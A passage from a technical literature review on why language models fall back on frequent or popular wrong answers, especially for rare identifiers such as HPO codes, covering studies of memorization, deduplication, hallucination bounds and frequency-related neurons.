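In the mixture model, λ therefore depends on the prompt as well as the fact. The same stored fact can have a high λ after a familiar passage and a low one after a bare question. A model could then fall back on a common answer even though it has stored the right one. But these facts come from an encyclopedia that developers are likely to include in training, so the results don't carry over to HPO codes, many of which hardly appear in any text.

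### Whether the wrong answers are popular

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared wrong answers with the right ones on questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on that person or place. All the models used greedy decoding. The table gives the results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

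| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Different answers as a share of all wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend towards more familiar names when they are wrong. Their main evidence is that 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. But if a model picked wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular. Only the share for birthplaces, which was the highest, is clearly above half.

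The birthplace errors do look like fallback. The cities ChatGPT wrongly named were more popular than the true birthplaces, and also more popular than the birthplaces it got right (a median of 132). On average, it gave each of these cities as the wrong answer for seven or eight players. Some of this repetition is expected, since many players come from the same big cities.

For film directors, by contrast, ChatGPT's wrong answers were mostly less famous than the true directors, and it rarely gave the same one twice. PopQA has a similar example. Asked who directed *The White Suit*, a Serbian film, GPT-3 named Sachin Kundalkar, who is not one of the world's most famous directors. A question about a film offers many clues to its director, such as the title and language, while a basketball player's name gives little indication of the player's city of birth. Models seem to fall back on frequent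 answers only when the question offers few clues and a small set of answers dominates.

A multiple-choice test can vary the popularity of the wrong answers while keeping the question the same. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 models this way on four sets of questions and reports that they choose well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici, whose popularity score was about a third as high. This is better evidence that popularity itself affects which answer a model gives. However, choosing from a list is easier than producing a name, and the list supplies a popular wrong answer that the model might not have produced without it.

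Abstention can also bias studies of wrong answers. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B gave fewer right answers as subjects became rarer. Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers, but GPT-4 gave fewer, so it must have declined to answer more often. A study of GPT-4's wrong answers would therefore leave out many of the questions it knew least about, where fallback is most likely.

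### Guesses set off by the question

A popular wrong answer can come from the type of question or from something particular in it. Saynova and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. They sort a model's predictions into four kinds:

- In *generic language modelling*, the model continues a text with an ordinary word and no fact is involved.
- In *guesswork*, it gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but the answer changes when the wording does.
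- In *heuristics recall*, the answer is stable but comes from a superficial clue.
- In *exact fact recall*, the model has memorized the fact and retrieves it.

They treated an answer as stable if it was among the model's three most likely predictions under at least five wordings of the question. They checked for superficial clues in three ways. They looked for answers that repeated part of the subject's name, asked the model in which city or country that name is common, and replaced the name with "He", "She" or "It" to see whether the answer was still among the ten most likely.

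This last check would flag the "London" answer for the invented Adam Doe, because "London" should also rank highly after "He was born in". The heuristics examples all use invented names. For exact recall, Saynova and colleagues used real subjects with widely read Wikipedia pages, and kept only correct answers that none of the checks flagged.

GPT-2 XL, an older base model, linked the invented "Balo Windhair" to Canadian citizenship and "Serok Nuvrome" to Ukrainian citizenship. The checks showed that the first answer came from the wording of the question and the second from the sound of the name. "Canada" is a default for the question type, like "red" for colours, and should appear for almost any name that gives no other clue. "Ukraine" is a default triggered by part of the question and would disappear if the name sounded Korean. GPT-3 made the same kind of error when it answered "France"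 to a question about what country Pierre is in, although the question meant the city in South Dakota.

The mixture model uses the same π for every question, so its frequency fallback covers only defaults for the question type. Defaults triggered by the topic need a π that depends on the clues, and the resulting answer may be rare overall. With HPO codes, answering HP:0001250 (seizure) to a question about skin would be a default for the question type. Giving the same code for an unfamiliar neurological sign could be a default triggered by the topic.

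These defaults can also produce correct answers. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study recall. For 510 of them, they found a clue that could explain the answer without any memory of the fact. In 355 of these cases, the clues included the wording of the question.

### What happens inside the network

Saynova and colleagues also used causal tracing to examine how GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models arrive at each kind of prediction. In this method, researchers add noise to the subject's name, which makes the original answer less likely, and then restore one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. For exact recall, the important states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. For guesswork, they were in the late layers at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.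 For heuristics, the importance of the states had no clear peak at the subject's name.

A second experiment blocked the end of the prompt from drawing on the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but it made answers due to the wording of the question more likely. One would expect this increase if the name adds evidence that competes with a default.

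The results are some of the best evidence so far that recall and default guesses are separate processes, as the mixture model assumes. But the exact-recall examples use well-known subjects and the heuristics examples use invented ones, so name familiarity could explain some of the difference. The patterns also changed somewhat with the probability of the answer. And because the researchers looked at the top three predictions, greedy decoding would never have produced some of these answers.

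Mixing examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork hides the differences between them. When each made up a third of the examples, the average looked like exact recall. Researchers who select only correct answers could therefore find a mechanism for recall and wrongly assume that it explains all of those answers.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, found a related competition when they put irrelevant text before a question. In Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models, lower layers represented the general class of answer, such as a language, and higher layers narrowed it to a specific one. One circuit used the question to do this and another used the irrelevant text, and the answer depended on their relative strength. The resulting wrong answers are of the right type but are based on the irrelevant text, so they need not be common.

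### Competing associations

If clues compete, a model can get a question wrong even though it knows the relevant facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) argues that many errors depend on the relative strength of two associations and not just on how rare the right answer is. In its opening example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The All-Stars clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

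They express the odds of the right answer against the wrong one as a product of two ratios:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] · [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

Here k_r and k_w are the associations, or "keys", that lead to the right and wrong answers, and x is the question. The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in training. The second compares how strongly each is connected with the question's words. Suppose the wrong association was five times as common, but the question's words fit the right one twice as well. If nothing else matters, the odds of the right answer are 2/5, and the model gives the wrong answer about 71% of the time when it samples. The model would favour the right answer only if the question fit the right association more than five times as well as the wrong one.

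The formula assumes that the model has learned both facts and that only two associations matter. Unlike the simple mixture, it makes the strength of a wrong answer depend on the question, so a common answer unrelated to the question's words would get little support.

Tong and colleagues tested this on questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. They used 1,066 questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had recalled the relevant facts in separate tests. They measured the model's preference between the scientists as the difference in average log-probability per token. When they replaced a key phrase, such as the name of an award, with an uninformative average vector, this preference shifted by an average of 0.453 on questions the model had got wrong and 0.500 on those it had got right. Replacing unrelated phrases of the same length shifted it by only 0.037 and 0.000, respectively.

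They then asked the model to describe each scientist. For the questions it had got wrong, the key phrase came up in 41% of descriptions of the scientist it came from and 8% of descriptions of the other one. The gap was about as large for the questions it had got right, so a strong association is not by itself a sign of error. The two phrases in a pair were associated with different scientists more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in right ones (13.7%). This difference supports the account but is modest.

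To test whether frequency causes these preferences, they trained three small models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Within each pair, they varied how much more often a shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew from zero to its maximum, the preference rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in a Qwen model, from 0.002 to 0.064 in a Llama model and from 0.013 to 0.564 in a Ministral model. Kandpal and colleagues had shown that removing text weakens the right answer, and this experiment shows that adding text can strengthen a competing answer. The size of the effect varies greatly between models.

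Competing associations probably explain only a minority of errors on ordinary trivia. Tong and colleagues classified the errors on TriviaQA, one of the question sets Kandpal and colleagues had used, and attributed 11.2% to a misleading association in the question, 47.6% to wrong knowledge and 37.4% to missing knowledge. Misleading associations accounted for 34.7% of errors on their full set of questions about scientists, which present the model with two plausible candidates. The labels are approximate, since they classed 14.6% of the errors as missing knowledge even among the questions selected because the model knew the facts.

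### Confident guesses about people the model has never met

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used synthetic biographies, which let them control exactly how strongly a clue was linked to an answer. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models on biographies of half of these people and kept the rest for testing.

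A setting called ρ controlled how strongly surnames predicted attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, such as the birth city. Otherwise the attribute was drawn at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0 the surname was no help in predicting the birth city, and at ρ = 0.9 it nearly always predicted the city correctly.

As ρ rose, the models' false answers became harder to detect. The detectors included measures of how probable the answer was, how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives, and a classifier that used the model's internal states to identify errors. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. Training a larger existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the same kind of biographies gave a similar result.

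Confidence stops being useful for detecting wrong guesses when the surname strongly predicts the city. Suppose there are 100 possible cities and the model has learned the statistics perfectly. At ρ = 0, its best guess about an unknown person has a probability of only 1%, which is easy to distinguish from a memorized answer with a probability near 100%. At ρ = 0.9, the city linked to the surname has a probability of about 90%. That guess is wrong for about one unknown person in ten, but the model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, because the surname is the only information it has. No confidence threshold can therefore separate the wrong guesses from the right ones.

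A model could give these answers without preferring common strings. If the surnames were spread evenly over the 100 cities, every city would be equally common, so frequency could not explain the model's choice. The model would still give one city with great confidence. As with the invented package names, a confident, repeated answer need not have been frequent in training.

Teaching the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. They refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Models with a billion parameters did no better at this than models with 100 million.

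Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ there, so they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Where the overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In the two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance when the overlap was greatest. This measure is an imperfect substitute for ρ because names can appear together when the answer is true as well as when it is a tempting mistake.

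Ni and colleagues found that when ChatGPT gave wrong answers about films and songs, its confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer (correlations of .50 and .66), but not with the popularity of the answer alone (−.11 and −.01). For these questions, confidence seems to depend more on how often the answer appears with the subject than on how common the answer is.

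Detectors can do better by examining the clues in the question instead of the model's confidence. Tong and colleagues removed the most influential phrase from a question and checked how the model's preference changed. In one case, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs, and removing "received an honorary doctorate" switched its preference to Stephen Hawking, the right answer. When the original answer was right, removing the phrase that most supported it more often left the model undecided. On questions whose facts Llama 3.1 8B knew, a detector trained on such changes ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 91% of the time, compared with 52% to 59% for three methods based on uncertainty. However, the detector compares two candidate answers, and a user who asks for an unknown code usually has only the model's answer.

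## Repeated training text and the effect of removing duplicates

A model can only fall back on a string that it has memorized, and memorization depends heavily on repetition. Researchers concerned with privacy and copyright have measured how heavily, using models whose training text is public so that they can count the copies of any passage. They have also tested whether deleting the extra copies before training reduces memorization. Their results apply only partly to identifiers, because they mostly study passages of 32 tokens or more, and an HPO code is about five tokens long.

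### Measuring verbatim memorization

To test for memorization, experimenters usually give the model the first part of a passage from its training text, let it continue by greedy decoding, and compare the output with the rest of the passage. Suppose the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it counts as having memorized the number.

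In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They required an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Testing the whole Pile would have taken a graphics processor more than 30 years, so they tested a sample of about 500,000 passages. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated passages, so they grouped passages by how many times each appeared in the Pile (6 to 8 times, for example, or 724 to 861) and took 1,000 from each group at each of ten lengths.

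A model can also complete a passage it hasn't memorized, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To see how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its matches must have come from memory.

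### Copies, model size and prompt length

The share of passages that the GPT-Neo models reproduced rose with the logarithm of model size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in model size, for example, added roughly 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the share climbed steadily up to about 900 copies. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages with a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% with a prompt of 450 tokens.

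These percentages are high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage 7% of the time. The smallest model did so 4% of the time, and the largest GPT-2 model 2%.

This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to recall stored facts when given only a bare question. A question such as "What is the HPO ID for palmar pits?" is short and probably doesn't resemble the database page or table that contained the code in the training data.

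Larger models memorize most of what smaller ones do, and much more. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the Pythia models with prompts and continuations of 32 tokens each. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the smallest model had, but these made up only 19.7% of the larger model's total.

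Memorization depends on more than the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words, and found that they memorized sequences with about 140 copies more often than sequences with slightly more copies. Many of the sequences with about 140 copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often 100-character strings occurred in the training text and how often models with up to 1.5 billion parameters generated them without a prompt. The models generated a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would have generated it only ten times as often. The models generated even the repeated strings less often than the training text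 contains them, and they hardly ever generated strings with a single copy.

If identifiers followed the same curve, frequency fallback would be much stronger than raw counts suggest. A code ten times as common as another would be a thousand times as likely to come up as a guess. Under the mixture model, it would be only ten times as likely.

Some of this steepness could be due to the length of the strings. A hundred characters of English is about 25 tokens, and the model has to get all of them right. If repetition raises the probability of each token from 0.75 to 0.99, the probability of the whole string rises about a thousandfold, from 0.00075 to 0.78. For the three chunks of digits in an HPO code, the same improvement raises the probability only from 0.42 to 0.97. However, Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same curve for strings of different lengths, which counts against this explanation.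 It is unclear whether the curve holds for strings as short as a code.

### Texts inserted a known number of times

People tend to copy certain kinds of text, such as licences and slogans, and these may also be easy to memorize. Counting copies in existing training data therefore can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting passages into the training text and randomly choosing how many times each appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models without the insertions, which made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

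More copies of a passage led to more memorization, and the larger models needed fewer copies. But the same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole of training. A count over the full training set is therefore an imperfect guide to which strings a model will favour.

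Exact matching also misses weak memories. For one set of passages, the 8-billion-parameter model gave text with 4 copies in its training data a measurably higher probability than text absent from that data, but exact reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies. Such weak memories can still matter for identifiers. In the mixture model's worked example, recall of about 4% was enough to make the right code more likely than the common one.

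Some of the inserted texts were biographies of invented people, each with a random ID that a model could not infer from the other details. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set supplied the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. It did much worse given only the name. Wei and colleagues also report that the models memorized IDs, email addresses and occupations differently from the other details, so a model can learn one fact from a biography and miss another.

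In the master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) found that models memorized random sequences faster than ordinary English under some conditions, so randomness alone doesn't make a string hard to memorize. Álvarez Lucendo argues that the speed of memorization depends on how easily the earlier text identifies the continuation.

Models also have enough capacity to store the codes. The thesis cites an estimate that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, so the nearly 19,000 HPO codes would need around 440,000 bits, or the capacity of some 120,000 parameters. Even the smallest GPT-Neo model has a thousand times as many. This calculation leaves out the names of the terms, but it suggests that models miss most codes because they rarely see them.

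### When the memorized text is the wrong answer

Tests of verbatim memorization usually count only correct continuations. Frequency fallback concerns wrong ones, and a few results from these studies bear on them.

Carlini and colleagues normally counted an output as memorized only if it matched the passage the prompt came from. They also searched the whole Pile for the prompt followed by the model's output. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the original passage, while 32.6% followed the same prompt somewhere in the Pile. About half of the outputs found in the Pile had therefore followed the prompt in a different document.

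For example, a standard copyright notice might appear on thousands of pages with the same wording but a different company name at the end. Greedy decoding can give only one of those names, probably a common one. This is close to frequency fallback, except that the prompt is ambiguous, whereas a question about the code for palmar pits has only one right answer.

When the smaller GPT-Neo models failed to reproduce a passage, they usually wrote something new on the same topic. In one example, the prompt was a list of quotations, and the next quotation in the original was by William James. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced it, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave it a different ending, credited it to Thomas Paine, and followed it with the saying, attributed to Edmund Burke, that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. That saying must be among the most copied quotations on the web,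 so the model may have fallen back on it, though one example is weak evidence.

A test with the Hubble models provides firmer evidence. Wei and colleagues used WinoGrande, a set of sentence pairs in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, one sentence might say that a jug did not fit in a box because it was too large, and the other that it did not fit because it was too small. "It" refers to the jug in the first sentence and the box in the second. The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training text. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen.

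Repetition apparently made the models prefer a memorized answer in a case where it was wrong. The sentences they saw were chosen at random, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. But the wrong answer came from an almost identical sentence, so this is more like a near-neighbour error than a fallback on something common and unrelated.

### Deduplication and copied output

If repetition causes memorization, removing repeated text should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two ways to remove duplicates and tested them on C4, a large collection of English web pages.

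The exact-substring method finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes the extra copies, leaving the rest of each document in place. It sorts every position in the data set alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list can find them.

The near-duplicate method removes whole documents. It first estimates the proportion of five-word sequences that two documents share, using short numerical summaries to avoid comparing every pair in full. For likely matches, it then calculates how many edits would turn one document into the other. If they are more than 80% similar by this measure, it treats them as duplicates.

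C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues still found that 7.18% of its tokens belonged to repeated 50-token runs. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original dataset and the two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training text.

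| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact substrings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 6 to 14, and the models predicted new text about as well as before or better. Kandpal and colleagues found an even larger drop when they compared the original model with the one trained after exact repeated substrings were removed. In a million samples from each model, the original produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, and the deduplicated model produced 68,090.

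When Carlini and colleagues prompted the same two models with passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, deduplication reduced the share they reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%, but it made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suggest that slightly different versions of these passages had escaped removal. This makes deduplication less useful for preventing frequency fallback, because the most repeated strings are the most likely to become defaults.

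Repetition can survive deduplication, as the Pythia models show. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes eight model sizes, with one model of each size trained on the original Pile and another on a version without near-duplicates. Deduplication shrank the Pile from 300 billion to 207 billion tokens.

However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with the smaller data set went through it almost one and a half times, which restored some of the repetition. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a model generated strings from its training text. Near-duplicate removal also leaves repeated passages in place when the documents around them differ. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) includes a group of test passages that the deduplicated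 Pythia models reproduce and whose 32-token continuations still occur more than five times in the deduplicated Pile.

### Why most identifiers would survive

Even perfect deduplication of long passages would not remove most repeated identifiers. Two medical papers might both contain "seizure (HP:0001250)", but they share only about ten tokens at that point. The exact-substring method removes only matches of at least 50 tokens, and the near-duplicate method keeps both papers because the rest of their text is different. If thousands of papers mention the code, nearly all of those mentions remain in the training data.

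Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. Lee and colleagues found that matches shorter than 10 tokens are common and account for 90% of tokens, because ordinary language reuses short phrases. Deleting every repeat of that length would destroy the text. They checked some matches of 25 tokens, found no false positives, and doubled the length to 50 to be safe.

Identifiers can survive deduplication. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, found many cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses in both the Pile and Dolma, although Dolma's creators had filtered and deduplicated it in several stages. Most of these strings occur only once, so their survival doesn't show how deduplication changes the relative frequencies of common and rare codes.

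Copied lists and boilerplate are the main exceptions. Suppose a training set contains 20 copies of the complete HPO list. A rare code appears nowhere else, while a common code also appears in 480 different papers. A third code appears in the list and as an example in help text that a website repeats on 2,000 pages. The table shows the effect of deduplication that leaves one copy of the list and one of the help text.

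| Code | Mentions before | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare code | 20 | 1 |
| Common code | 500 | 481 |
| Example in the help text | 2,020 | 2 |

Deduplication removes the advantage of the code from the help text, so a model that used to fall back on that code would probably stop. But the common code goes from 25 to 481 times as frequent as the rare one. Deduplication could therefore make frequency fallback worse, because it removes most of the model's chances to learn the rare code but very few copies of the code most likely to replace it.

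Removing near-duplicates could have a similar effect on databases. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and differed only in details such as names, places and dates. For example, two travel adverts had nearly the same wording but different departure countries. A website with one page per HPO term may follow the same pattern. If its pages are similar enough, the method would keep one and delete the others, along with codes that may appear in few other places.

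Facts can also recur in different words, which neither method would detect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of their biographies with paraphrases, the models still learned the details. When the number of copies was high, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone better after seeing paraphrases than after seeing the same text each time. This suggests that a code mentioned in many different papers will be easier to recall when answering a question than one that appears equally often in copies of a single page.

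None of these studies compared the wrong identifiers that models give with and without deduplication, so the effect on frequency fallback can only be inferred. The Pythia models would allow a direct comparison. Bombieri and colleagues found that Pythia-12B repeatedly gave a small set of codes, and they could put the same questions to the version trained on deduplicated text. If that version gave much the same codes, the result would support the argument that identifiers are too short for deduplication to affect. If it gave different codes, copied pages had probably made the original ones common.

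### Facts that appear only once

Removing copies may also make it harder for models to learn true facts, because repetition helps them learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, shows why facts that appear only once in the training text are a problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends their result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

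Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. It gives the birthdays of 80 people ten times each and those of another 200 people once each. The 200 facts that appear only once, called singletons, make up 20% of the statements. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. Here, about one in five further statements should give the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

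A base model learns to imitate its source, so about a fifth of the birthday statements it writes should also be new. But the model has no way to work out a birthday it has never seen. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false. In simplified form, the bound is:

error rate ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration

Miscalibration measures how far a model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies of statements. A model that only repeated one memorized birthday would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated because it would never write about anyone else. The bound therefore allows a model to avoid errors by favouring familiar facts. This is harmless when the model can write about anyone, but not when someone asks about a particular person.

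Deduplication can raise this minimum error rate. Suppose that 40 of the 80 people who appeared ten times did so only because other websites had copied the same page. With one copy of each page, the text contains 400 statements about the other 40 people, 40 about the people on the copied pages, and the original 200 singletons. Singletons now make up 240 of the 640 statements, so a calibrated model would make errors in at least about 37.5% of its birthday statements, compared with 20% before.

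The increase looks worse than it is for someone asking about a particular person. The 200 people mentioned once were hard to learn about with or without the duplicates. Only questions about the 40 people from the copied pages become harder, because their birthdays now appear in the training text once instead of ten times.

The bound limits how many errors a model makes but doesn't predict which wrong answers it gives. If the model has no information about a date, its guesses should be spread over the year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. The model doesn't seem to have fallen back on one common date, though 1 January is a frequent placeholder in databases.

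### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on lists containing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts (another word for singletons) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose from about 0% to 50%. The error rate could stay below the share of monofacts because the models also became less well calibrated.

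They then deliberately increased miscalibration by counting some of the training examples an extra time. In some cases, doing this for 312 of 5,000 examples halved the rate of false lists. When they did it for every example, the rate returned to its starting point because the proportions were the same as before.

In their main experiment, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. Each biography contained a name, date of birth, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. In one test, 27.65% of the facts were monofacts. After two-thirds of the training, they began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements in the smaller T5 model's free-form text fell by about 40%.

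A shift in the model's output towards the repeated biographies could explain much of this fall. With ten copies each, they made up about 34% of the examples in the last part of training (0.50 out of 1.45). If the model took about a third of its statements from these biographies and got them right, its overall error rate would fall by about a third even if it had learned nothing about anyone else.

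This can't be the whole explanation, because the same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. They improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither type of model. GPT-2 writes one token after another, as most current chatbots do, so any improvement repetition could bring to them is probably closer to GPT-2's smaller one.

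Miao and Kearns also measured accuracy on prompts that asked for a particular detail, such as a named person's birthday, which is closer to asking for an identifier. With late repetition, the T5 model's accuracy stayed at roughly its earlier level, while the model trained without it continued to improve slowly. Repetition therefore reduced false statements when the prompt left the content open, but it didn't improve answers to specific questions.

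Miao and Kearns chose the examples to repeat at random, so some extra copies went to facts that were already common. They expect that repeating only monofacts would work better. For identifiers, that would mean adding mentions of rare codes, which would also narrow the frequency gap between rare and common codes.

Miao and Kearns warn that repeating an arbitrary selection of facts could make models inclined to bring them up. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

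## Inside the network: the pull towards frequent tokens and the weak signal to abstain

Repetition affects which strings a model can reproduce, but it doesn't explain how one of them becomes the answer to a question about something else. To study this, researchers measure and alter the numbers a network computes before its output. They have found processes that could produce frequency fallback, and others that could lead the model to guess when it should abstain. Their experiments used images, ordinary text and general questions, so applying the results to identifiers requires some further reasoning.

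### Drift towards a constant answer

If a network had to give the same output for every input, the best choice would be the output with the lowest average loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution:

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the solution gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, the solution gives every picture a 70% probability of cat and 30% of dog.

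Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar inputs, such as noisy photographs, or sketches after training on photographs. The outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution as the inputs became less familiar. One exception was adversarial inputs, which people alter deliberately to fool a network.

Kang and colleagues argue that the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, while the biases stay the same and make up more of the output. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, they calculated what the output would be if no signal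 reached one of the last layers. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

This is a plausible origin for the frequency term in the mixture model, but it would produce frequency fallback only if the network ignored "palmar pits" and still used "What is the HPO ID for". The network would then fall back on the frequencies of HPO codes. If it ignored the whole question, it would fall back on the overall frequencies of tokens, and its most likely outputs would be commas and words like "the". The question is also mostly ordinary English, so it is much less unusual for a language model than a sketch is for a network trained on photographs.

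The only language model in the 2023 experiments was DistilBERT, a small model that classified Amazon reviews and didn't write text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned it on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions. In both, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The right answers to unfamiliar questions, which the base model did badly on, were also spread evenly in the first version, but were half B and half C in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread, and those of the other model approached half B and half C.

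The model's default answer here follows the frequencies of answers to unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning, not the frequencies of strings in the original training text. In a second test, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model then defaulted to that answer on unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

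The wrong codes a chatbot gives most often could therefore come partly from its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can't explain the codes that Pythia-12B kept repeating, because Pythia-12B is a base model.

### Neurons that adjust common tokens

A drift towards overall token frequencies should be visible in the last layer of a language model, just before it chooses a token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024) looked for this drift in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They chose this model because its training text, the Pile, was public, so they could count how often each token occurs. These counts give the unigram distribution, which ignores context.

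They found what they call token frequency neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation determines how strongly it adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal vector. A token frequency neuron raises or lowers the score of each token, known as its logit, in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. In an idealized case where it adds c times the log frequency to every logit, the new probabilities are

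P_new(i) ∝ P_old(i) · p(i)^c

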